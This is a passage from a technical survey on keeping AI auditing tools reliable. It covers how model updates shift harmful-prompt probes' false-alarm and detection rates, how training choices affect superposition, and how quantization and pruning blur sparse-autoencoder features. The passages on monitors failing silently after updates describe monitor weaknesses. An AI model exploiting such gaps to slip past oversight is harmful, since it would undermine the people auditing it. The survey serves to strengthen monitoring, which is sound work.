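| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The AUROC rule, built from Duan's criteria for a stale probe, missed nearly all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to any change in the score distribution, even one that has no effect near the threshold, so it also flagged almost half the harmless updates.

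With 1,000 stored prompts, counting the flagged ones works about as well as the formula. The formula is more useful with a small stored set. Only about two of 200 benign prompts should exceed a 1% threshold, too few to count reliably, whereas all 200 contribute to the mean and standard deviation. With 200 prompts, the formula separated damaged from undamaged cells better than counting did.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because the 156 cells come from only seven updates and layers of the same model tend to fail together. For Qwen2.5-7B, the check detected about one of the three damaged layers.

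### Resetting the threshold

If an update changes the probe's false-positive rate, the deployer can run the stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that 1% of the new scores reach it. This works however the update changed the scores, because the false-positive rate depends only on the benign scores and the threshold. In all nine Phase 1 cells, the average false-positive rate after resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts was between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

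Detection then depends on how well the new model separates the classes. For Mistral on Aegis, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. Apart from the two Mistral results, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

The averages also hide how far a single reset can miss. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of benign samples,

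n ≈ 4/(r²p),

where p is the target rate and r the relative error to allow, with about 95% confidence. Holding a 1% rate to within 25% takes 6,400 prompts. With 1,000, the rule gives an r of 0.63, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. For a 0.1% target, the same 25% precision takes 64,000 prompts.

A deployer who needs a ceiling on the false-alarm rate has to set the threshold higher. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that 95% confidence in a rate of at most 5% requires at least 59 independent benign examples, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. It adds that this minimum guarantees nothing about detection. By the same reasoning, a 1% ceiling requires at least 299 examples. With 1,000 examples, the threshold would go at about the fifth-highest benign score instead of the tenth, so the probe would miss some cases it would otherwise detect.

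### Why realignment often misses the target

Realigning the new activations to the old ones worked well for AUROC in Duan's benchmark, but it is much less reliable for keeping the false-positive rate on target. Shire and Kim realigned the nine Phase 1 cells, the nine Phase 2 updates and nine LoRA fine-tunes, and kept the old threshold. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a ridge map, and in 13 with a Procrustes map. Ranking was fine throughout, but it had also been fine before realignment.

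A realignment map minimizes the average error over all activations, but a 1% threshold depends on the extreme end of the scores, where small errors can greatly change the false-alarm rate. If scores are normal, an error of 0.3 standard deviations in their mean is enough to double a 1% rate without changing AUROC. Ridge maps may also pull realigned scores toward their average, because a least-squares prediction usually varies less than the thing it predicts. Shire and Kim's tests of that explanation gave mixed results.

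Another simple repair is to update the probe's input scaling, but this can fail badly. The probe standardizes each activation by its mean and standard deviation over the training prompts, half of which were harmful. Re-estimating the mean and standard deviation for the new model on the same prompts brought the false-positive rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target. Re-estimating them on realistic traffic, only 1% of it harmful, left the rate at 5 to 24 times its target. Because nearly all of that traffic is benign, the new scaling moves the average benign prompt to where the midpoint between the two classes used to be, much closer to the threshold.

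### Which benign prompts to store

A reset restores the rate only for prompts like the stored ones. When Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on WildGuardMix's benign prompts rose by only 17%, so someone checking only those prompts would have noticed nothing wrong. But the probe flagged XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts 2.2 times as often as before. Tsatsos's probes also flagged more of OR-Bench's harmless prompts after distillation, 38–68% compared with 29–42% on the base models.

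Recent live traffic would keep the prompts representative, but nobody has labelled which of them are harmful. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the share of traffic above the threshold constant across the update. It worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts made up most of the traffic above the threshold. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and on Aegis the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

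Little is known about how far these results extend to other probes. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave similar results in Phase 1, with the false-alarm rate doubling in seven of nine cells instead of eight. But every probe in the study was meant to detect harmful prompts, and a probe for deception or personal information might need quite different benign examples to set its threshold.

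## How regularization and data shape superposition and polysemanticity

Polysemanticity and superposition make it harder to audit a model by examining neurons one at a time or separating a layer's activations into features. Researchers have changed both in toy models (very small networks trained on simplified data) by adjusting weight decay, dropout and the statistics of the data. They have run few related tests on language models, and none seems to have measured how these settings affect superposition itself.

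### Telling superposition and polysemanticity apart

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one cause, because a layer that stores more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for more than one feature. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer stores two features on separate neurons, with strengths f₁ and f₂. Shi and colleagues rotate this representation by 45°, so that the neurons hold (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still at right angles.

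A refitted linear probe works just as well after such a rotation, but superposition can also cause problems for probes and sparse autoencoders because overlapping features interfere with each other.

Elhage and colleagues explain that it is reasonable to expect one feature per neuron only in some parts of a network. Nothing ties features to single coordinates of the residual stream, but inside an MLP the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favours features that line up with neurons. Even there, few neurons have simple descriptions. The blog post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons. The short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%).

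The post lists several causes of polysemanticity other than superposition. A neuron may represent a blend of two properties that usually occur together, or a computation may need neurons that mix inputs. For example, a network can multiply x by y using the squares of x + y and x − y, so its neurons respond to both inputs. The post's author still expects superposition to explain much of the polysemanticity in real models, and knows of no real model in which anyone has demonstrated another cause.

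Counting polysemantic neurons is also harder than it seems. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) notes that the inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic may share a word. For example, a neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be detecting the word rather than two concepts.

### Why sparse data favours superposition

The simplest useful example has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. To read the features back, a decoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies ReLU to remove negative values. If each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), there are four cases:

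| Features present | Dot products | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

With one of the three features present, ReLU removes the interference. With two, the decoder identifies the right features but halves their strength. With all three, the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

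The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third, which gives an error of 1 whenever the third is present. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the average error is p when the third feature is dropped and 1.5p² + 1.5p³ when the features overlap. Overlap is better when p is below about 0.46. At p = 0.1 its error is 0.0165, compared with 0.1 for dropping a feature, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.00015, compared with 0.01. Sparse data favours superposition because its features are rarely present together and so rarely interfere.

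*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this as a problem of dividing up a limited number of dimensions. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. For a feature with direction wᵢ, it is

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes the feature itself. In the 120° example each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three add up to the two available dimensions. In that paper's toy model, as Shi and colleagues describe it, the most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between can share.

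The effect of superposition on an auditor's tool depends on what the tool is used to recover. A bound in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that the best linear decoder for the 120° example recovers only two thirds of the variance in each feature's strength, however sparse the features are. But a linear probe with a threshold of 0.25, used only to detect whether the first feature is present, makes a mistake only when all three features are present.

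Interference between any two features can be much smaller in a wide network. When many directions share m dimensions, their typical overlap can be as low as about 1/√m, which is 0.016 for a width of 4,096. But if 100 other features are present at full strength and their overlaps have random signs, the combined interference is typically about 0.16.

Experiments on small transformers also suggest that superposition depends on sparse features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) took transformers that reverse or sort short sequences and compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. Once the networks had about one feature per dimension, further compression removed features rather than packing several into each dimension, and eventually ruined performance. Bereska and colleagues think this happened because these tasks use most of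 their features on every input. Adding more text with this property to a language model's training data might therefore reduce superposition, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Features that occur together

In the 120° example, interference is pure noise because the features are independent, but words in real text are not independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages, using a 10,000-word vocabulary. The network had to compress each list into far fewer than 10,000 dimensions and then reconstruct it.

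When two words often appear together, overlap between their directions can help the network reconstruct them. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a little interference from "December" moves the reconstruction of "Christmas" in the right direction. The effect is stronger for "Beatles". The network could hardly reconstruct that word when it was the only one present, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

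This gives related words similar directions, and months form a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear together. Language models have similar clusters and circles, including the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. This can mislead auditors, because a probe that reads along the "Christmas" direction may respond to a text that only mentions December and snow.

Sparse autoencoders may also have trouble separating features that often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues from theory that a dictionary entry tends to mix features that are often present together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90% of texts occur together in 81% of them, so the theory implies that they are more likely to be mixed than two perfectly correlated features that appear in only 1% of texts. A change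 in the data mixture could therefore make a dictionary harder to interpret by changing how often features occur together, even if each feature stayed equally common.

### Weight decay in toy models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that weight decay can control superposition directly. Their autoencoder had 1,000 independent features, some much more common than others, and between 10 and 100 dimensions. They counted a feature as represented if its vector Wᵢ was longer than one half, so the represented fraction is

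φ = (number of features with |Wᵢ| > 1/2) / n,

where n is the number of features. The cutoff is not arbitrary, because the lengths cluster near 0 and 1.

With small weight decay, the fraction of features the network represented, φ, was close to 1, so superposition was strong. With large weight decay, φ fell to roughly m/n, or about one feature per dimension. For a network with 39 dimensions, this is a drop from nearly 1,000 features to about 39. The result held for several distributions of feature frequency.

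A likely explanation is that weight decay shrinks every vector at the same relative rate, while the data lengthens a vector only when its feature appears, so the vectors of rare features disappear first. Common features had longer vectors, and the features with the longest vectors overlapped less with one another. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that linear maps work best for facts that are common in the pretraining data.

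Liu, Liu and Gore varied weight decay from −1 to 1, so "small" weight decay here includes negative values, which push each vector toward a length of 1 instead of shrinking it. In their main comparison, a setting of −1 produced strong superposition and 0.1 produced weak superposition. Language models are usually trained with 0.1 too, but the two values aren't comparable, because the networks, losses and training schedules differ.

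Networks with stronger superposition also had lower loss than others of the same width. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that developers could encourage superposition to make small models perform better. If this works in language models, a change that developers make for efficiency could leave auditors with more interference.

### Weight decay with correlated data

Prieto and colleagues found a different effect of weight decay. In their 200-dimensional networks, words formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay.

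The proposed explanation is that weight decay penalizes the total squared length of the feature vectors. To store d features and filter out the interference with ReLU, a network needs a vector of length about 1 for each, so the total is about d. If the features are correlated, the network can instead keep only the m strongest patterns of co-occurrence and reconstruct each feature partly from those it co-occurs with, which reduces the total to m. With 10,000 words as features and 800 dimensions, the total falls from about 10,000 to 800. Weight decay therefore favours a low-rank structure, in which many words vary along a few common patterns.

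In both studies, weight decay discourages a network from storing many separate full-length vectors. With independent features, as in Liu, Liu and Gore's study, the network can reduce the total length of its vectors only by dropping features. If the features are correlated words, it can instead shorten the vectors and let them reinforce one another, so much of the overlap remains.

The represented fraction φ would probably miss this. If 10,000 vectors have a total squared length of 800, their typical length is √0.08, or about 0.28. Most would be shorter than the cutoff of one half, even though the network could still reconstruct many of the words from context. A drop in φ on real text would therefore not prove that superposition had disappeared.

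Real data can also produce both arrangements in one network. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. A linear probe would probably work better on the frequent words. All of these networks are autoencoders with a single hidden layer, so they show that weight decay can have these effects but don't show how large the effects are in a transformer.

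### Weight decay in language models

The main evidence from language models comes from Han and colleagues, who pretrained models with Llama-2 and OLMo-2 architectures and up to 4 billion parameters, using different amounts of weight decay. They trained linear probes on the last token's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative and news articles by topic. Stronger decay generally gave more accurate probes at every layer and in all five groups of models. Accuracy did not always rise between neighbouring decay settings, but this is fairly good evidence that weight decay makes some properties easier to read from a model's activations.

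Han and colleagues did not measure superposition, so their result isn't evidence that it decreased. Weaker interference could explain the result, but so could the kind of shared structure found in Prieto's networks, since sentiment and topic are broad properties that affect many words. Probing for a rare property would be a better test. In the toy models with independent features, rare features disappear first as weight decay increases, so strong decay might make common properties easier to detect and rare ones harder.

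Han and colleagues also studied attention. Each attention component uses a matrix to determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and the matrix's rank is the number of independent patterns it can use. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, raising weight decay to 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank, while the default of 0.1 left it nearly full. Fewer patterns might make attention simpler to analyse, but nobody has tested this.

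The weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss can make a model less readable than a stronger setting would. When Han and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 140 tokens per parameter, decay of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. A team choosing by this loss alone would pick 0.1, although stronger decay tended to make probes more accurate. But 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning, so a team choosing by those results might pick the more readable model without considering auditing. With only 20 tokens per parameter, even the pretraining loss was lowest at 0.5 to 1.0.

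Liu, Liu and Gore looked for superposition in language models but did not test the effect of weight decay in them. They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature, they measured overlaps between the vectors in the final matrix that turns activations into token scores. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the dimension of the vectors, as their toy model predicts for strong superposition.

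Some overlap between token vectors is unavoidable, because more than 50,000 tokens have to share a few thousand dimensions. The result also concerns output tokens, not internal features such as harm or truth. Liu, Liu and Gore expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models, but they leave open why models trained with ordinary settings show so much of it. They suggest the loss function may matter, or that wide models have enough room for many nearly perpendicular vectors.

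### Polysemantic neurons in a network with room to spare

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that superposition is not the only cause of polysemanticity. Training can produce polysemantic neurons even when a layer is wide enough to give each feature its own neuron. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from chance at the start of training, not from a shortage of neurons.

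*Incidental polysemanticity* analyzes an autoencoder with a penalty on the total size of its activations. Initially, random weights connect every feature weakly to every neuron. Training strengthens each connection in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens all connections by the same amount. Large connections therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one it was most strongly connected to at the start.

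Two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, where m is now the number of neurons. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(2m) pairs collide in this way. If both connections to the neuron have the same sign, the features interfere, and the interference pushes at least one off the neuron. In about half of the collisions the signs are opposite, so one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. ReLU then separates them at the output, so training does not push either feature off the neuron.

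For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this predicts about 2.5 polysemantic neurons, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. The count falls below one only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, so getting rid of incidental polysemanticity by adding width takes far more neurons than features.

The toy model may exaggerate the effect. A commenter on the report objected that no training example contains two features at once, so sharing a neuron does no harm, and predicted far less polysemanticity if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice, but agreed that the frequency was worth testing. They also acknowledge that developers seldom use this activation penalty. In a later paper, Lecomte and colleagues identify noise as another possible trigger of polysemanticity.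 Dropout is a common source of noise.

### Dropout and redundancy

Dropout randomly disables neurons during training, so a feature that depends on a single neuron sometimes disappears. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) compares this to sending a message over a noisy line. If a network stores information without redundancy and each layer loses a fraction D of it, only (1 − D)ᴺ remains after N layers, or about 8% with 10% dropout and 24 layers. A redundant code can repair the damage at each layer and preserve close to 1 − D, or 90%, through all the layers.

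Redundancy protects features from dropout but uses up neurons. With 10% dropout, the chance of losing all four copies of a feature is one in 10,000. But if a layer of 64 neurons keeps four copies of each feature, and no two features share a neuron, it holds 16 features instead of 64. To hold more with the same protection, the layer has to let features share neurons, which makes those neurons polysemantic.

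This is how a network can have less superposition and still be more polysemantic. Consider two layers with four neurons each:

- The first layer stores five features. Three have a neuron each, and the other two share the fourth neuron with opposite signs. There are 1.25 features per neuron, so the layer uses superposition, but only one of its neurons is polysemantic.
- The second layer stores two features, each spread over all four neurons. One has the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) and the other (1, 1, −1, −1). These patterns are at right angles, so there is no superposition, but every neuron responds to both features.

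An auditor who reads single neurons would do better with the first layer, but a linear probe would work better on the second, where it could recover both features exactly.

Bereska and colleagues tested the effect of dropout on the number of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated each dictionary feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is

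F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated with reference values calculated from the weights (r = 0.94).

They then trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons to decide whether the number of ones among certain input bits was odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 90%, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The narrowest networks lost the most, as expected if redundancy takes up space that features could otherwise use.

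Bereska and colleagues only propose redundancy as an explanation. A simpler one is that networks with heavy dropout learned less, which their experiment doesn't rule out because accuracy fell along with the number of features. The experiment also counted features without measuring how polysemantic the neurons were. Marshall and Kirchner's own experiments, on image autoencoders, found signs of greater redundancy with more dropout. Together the studies make it plausible that dropout reduces superposition while spreading features over more neurons, but no one has measured both changes in the same network.

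Dropout may have little practical effect on current language models, because many developers no longer use it in pretraining. If they bring it back as they train repeatedly on limited data, it would be a bigger concern for auditors who rely on single neurons than for those who use probes.

### Sparse activations and experts

The strongest evidence that training choices affect neurons in transformers comes from changing the architecture, not from weight decay or dropout. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies networks that set all but their strongest activations to zero. It scores 100 neurons in each model by how accurately a description of each neuron identifies the inputs that activate it, with 0.5 being chance.

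| Model | Width setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest | 1 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 4 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 32 | 0.667 |
| Sparse activations | 32 | 0.866 |

Width alone helped only a little. This is consistent with superposition, since the features might still outnumber the neurons, and with incidental polysemanticity, which persists in wide layers. The comparison at equal loss matters more for auditing because it shows that a good loss doesn't guarantee readable neurons. Two models predicted text about equally well, but one had far more interpretable neurons. However, the score doesn't measure superposition, and few developers train models this way. Making the weights sparse is a separate technique, used in auditing mainly to simplify circuits.

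Mixture-of-experts models are much more common. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared an ordinary network that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions with toy mixture-of-experts models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension held fewer features, because features in different experts can't interfere with each other.

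The ordinary network reconstructed its inputs somewhat better, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues call the experts more "monosemantic", but by this they mean that the experts have less superposition. They note that neurons can remain polysemantic if features don't line up with individual neurons. A developer who chooses a mixture of experts to save computation might therefore make features easier to separate without making single neurons any easier to interpret.

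Researchers could test whether weight decay has a similar effect in language models by training identically configured sparse autoencoders on models like Han and colleagues' and comparing the numbers of effective features. They would also need to score individual neurons and fit probes for both common and rare properties. Together, these measurements would distinguish a real reduction in superposition from a rotation, a loss of rare features or a shift toward the shared structure that Prieto and colleagues found.

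## How quantization, pruning and fine-tuning affect sparse-autoencoder features

Training a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a lot of compute, so auditors would like to keep using the same one when the model changes. Mild quantization leaves nearly all SAE features unchanged, but coarser quantization degrades many of them. After chat fine-tuning, the old SAE usually still reconstructs the model's activations, though some of its features activate on different text than before.

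Researchers can freeze the original model's SAE dictionary and apply it to both the original and the changed model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned on four tasks, so that any change in the features must come from the model. Other researchers train a second dictionary on the changed model and look for matching features, but some of the differences they find come from SAE training itself, which produces somewhat different features each time.

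### Rounding a weight

Round-to-nearest is the simplest kind of quantization. It replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step s:

ŵ = s · round(w/s), where s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1).

Here b is the number of bits, and the maximum is over the weights that feed the same output. Suppose the largest is 0.62. At 6 bits the step is 0.62/31 = 0.02, so a weight of 0.137 becomes 7 × 0.02 = 0.14. At 4 bits the step is 0.62/7 = 0.089, and the same weight becomes 0.177. Removing a bit roughly doubles the error. In Gemma-2-2B, Duan measured an average error of about 1% of a typical weight's size at 8 bits and 21% at 4 bits.

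### How many features survive

Duan applied frozen SAEs to Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M before and after rounding, using the same text. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its token-by-token strengths in the original and rounded models. A feature "survives" if this correlation is above 0.9, is "degraded" if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and is "damaged" if it is below 0.5.

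| Bits | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Gemma-2-2B: damaged | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity | Pythia-70M: survived | Pythia-70M: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371% |

When Gemma is quantized to 6 bits, nearly half of its features do not survive, but none falls below 0.5, so rounding has degraded them without destroying them. At 4 bits, most are damaged.

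These percentages cover only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens in Wikipedia text, which is 7,144 of the 16,384 in the Gemma dictionary. A feature for something like bomb-making would probably fire too rarely in that text to be included, so the results leave out many of the features that matter most to a safety auditor.

Most strikingly, Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits while 18.7% of the features degraded. The improvement appeared in all five random text samples Duan tried. When Duan gave the model more context, perplexity also improved at 6 bits.

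However, Gemma's perplexity was strangely high even before rounding, at 459 with short blocks of text and 46 with longer ones. Short blocks can't be the whole reason, because *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports 410 for the same model but only 17.7 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma seems to have been predicting this text badly, and a small disturbance could improve bad predictions by accident. In Pythia, perplexity rose with every bit removed. The Pythia results still support the weaker claim that a small change in perplexity can accompany a larger change in features, since at 7 bits perplexity rose by 2.3% and 13.7% of features degraded.

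### What the survival rate depends on

The share of features that survive depends strongly on the correlation cutoff, set here at 0.9. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. For Gemma at 6 bits, the median correlation is 0.903, so about half the features fail at a cutoff of 0.9, and many of them could pass at a slightly lower one.

A simple model shows how much disturbance the cutoff allows. If rounding adds independent noise to a feature's strength, the correlation is

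r = 1/√(1 + q²),

where q is the noise's standard deviation divided by the feature's own. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to q = 0.48, so a feature fails once the noise is about half as large as its normal variation. Such a feature may still be useful to an auditor. Duan did not test whether blurred features keep their meaning, or whether changing them still affects the model's behaviour as before.

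Correlation can also overstate how well a feature is preserved. If a feature fired at half its old strength on every token, its correlation with its old activations would be exactly 1, but an alarm with a fixed activation threshold would miss many cases.

The layer affects feature survival even more than the cutoff does. In Pythia at 6 bits, 99.95% of features survive at layer 2 and 62.4% at layer 4. This may be because errors from successive layers add up in the residual stream, although the two layers also have different dictionaries. Duan tested only layer 12 of Gemma, so the 51.3% figure applies to that layer, not the whole model.

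The rounding method probably makes the 4-bit results worse than they would be in practice. Developers often use methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which choose rounded values more carefully to limit error, and Duan tested neither. Developers would also be unlikely to release a model whose perplexity had risen by 46%. The 6-bit and 7-bit results are more relevant to whether ordinary checks miss damage, because perplexity changed little at those precisions.

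### Which features blur

Strong features survive much more often than weak ones. Duan sorted Gemma's features by their peak strength in the original model. After quantization to 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. The noise model predicts this if rounding disturbs all features by similar amounts. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the correlation to 0.98 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but to 0.83 for one with a standard deviation of 0.3.

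An auditor can therefore use statistics from the original model to estimate which features quantization puts at risk. Duan trained a classifier on four such statistics, including how often each feature fires and its maximum activation. The classifier predicted which features would survive 6-bit quantization with an AUROC of 0.97 for Gemma and 0.92 for Pythia. Duan trained and tested it on features from the same model, so an auditor would first need results from some quantized version to train it.

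### Why a probe can keep working

Quantization rarely harmed the frozen probes in Duan's benchmark, even though it blurred many SAE features. Activation changes at right angles to a probe's direction don't affect its output, and the same is true of an SAE feature before its ReLU step, so this property can't explain why features look more fragile.

Much of the difference arises because a feature must keep nearly the same relative strength on each token to survive, while a probe only has to score harmful prompts above harmless ones to keep its AUROC. In the earlier worked example, the two classes were 4 standard deviations apart and the AUROC was 0.998. If rounding adds noise as large as the spread within each class, the separation falls to 4/√2 = 2.83 and the AUROC to 0.977. Noise that large relative to a feature's own spread would lower its correlation to 0.71, well below the cutoff.

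Many of the thousands of features in a dictionary are weak. Because of the ReLU step, a small error can also switch on or off a feature that is close to its threshold.

The two studies used different quantization methods, and no one seems to have run both tests on the same quantized model. A direct test would use individual SAE features as classifiers and compare their AUROC before and after quantization. Some features that fail Duan's cutoff would probably still classify text well.

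### Counting neurons instead

Singh and Sajjad (2025) report more reassuring results in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. They found no drastic change in neurons when they quantized models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters to 8 and 4 bits. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, for example, 23.35% of neurons were "dead" (inactive on all the test text) at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits.

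This doesn't contradict Duan's results, because neurons can change while their counts stay the same. For example, rounding could blur every active neuron without changing the number of dead ones. Singh and Sajjad also used a better 4-bit method than round-to-nearest, which may have done less damage.

Singh and Sajjad counted "salient" neurons, those that contribute most to the model's answers, in the first, middle and last layers, and some of their counts changed considerably after quantization. In Mistral-7B the total fell from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits, and the first-layer count fell from 513 to 142. An auditor who studied those neurons at 16 bits would need to check them again after quantization. Settling whether ordinary 4-bit quantization blurs features would require repeating Duan's token-by-token comparison with the quantizers that Singh and Sajjad used.

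### Pruning

Magnitude pruning sets a model's smallest weights to zero. A method called Wanda also considers how large an input each weight usually receives, and removes the weights with the lowest scores

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of input j over a sample of text. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 10 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1 scores 0.5. Of these two, magnitude pruning would remove the first and Wanda the second.

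Pruning seems to damage largely the same features as rounding. Duan removed about 16% of Gemma's weights by magnitude, which raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. Only 38.6% of features survived pruning, fewer than survived rounding, and the reported overlap implies that nearly every feature that failed after rounding also failed after pruning. This fits the idea that weak features are vulnerable to any disturbance.

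Borobia and colleagues compared the two pruning methods by training new SAEs on the original and pruned versions of three models. They counted a feature as surviving if its direction and that of a feature in the other version's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model | Weights removed | Features matched, magnitude / Wanda | Perplexity, original / magnitude / Wanda |
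|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 52.1% / 66.9% | 64 / 333 / 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 21.3% / 79.4% | 410 / 2,359 / 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 51.1% / 71.1% | 17.7 / 2,583 / 53.1 |

Wanda preserved more features in every case. In Gemma 2 and Llama it also harmed the model's predictions much less, so the features may have survived because the whole model was less damaged. In Gemma 3, however, Wanda kept more features but left perplexity higher, so perplexity would have been a poor guide to which pruned model the old features described better.

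Rare features survived much more often than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. This pattern was strong in 15 of 17 conditions. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb common features because they depend on weights that many features share.

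The way they trained the SAEs may have exaggerated how much more vulnerable frequently firing features are. When they trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting points, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched. The much higher match rates between original and pruned models therefore probably depend on giving both SAEs the same starting point. Training adjusts a rare feature less often, so its direction may stay close to that starting point in both SAEs and match regardless of what pruning did. Duan's frozen SAEs don't have this problem and show the same pattern, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

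Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features have more effect on the model's predictions. They removed features one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features had almost the same effect (0.695 and 0.696 in the original Gemma 3), and the gap was at most 1.2% in any model. The researchers conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

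This test may not have been sensitive enough to find a difference. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the predictions with those of the untouched model. The reconstruction missed over a third of the variance in Gemma 3's activations, so it would have changed the predictions even with every feature present. This error is the same for both groups and could easily hide the effect of a single feature. A better baseline would be the model running on the full reconstruction. Still, the results don't suggest that the features an auditor loses are the unimportant ones.

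### Reusing a dictionary on a pruned model

Training a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a pruned model may bring little benefit. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of Gemma-2-2B's weights with the pruning method Wanda. At layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's residual stream, and an SAE trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. The gap was larger for the MLP output, where the original SAE explained 63.1% and the new one explained 75.0%.

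Gupte and colleagues also tested whether the features separate related facts, so that an auditor can change the country the model links to a city without changing the language it links to that city. For the MLP output, the original SAE did better than the retrained one on all six types of fact. This is surprising because the retrained SAE fits the pruned model more closely. The original may have done better only because the retrained SAE was a weak baseline.

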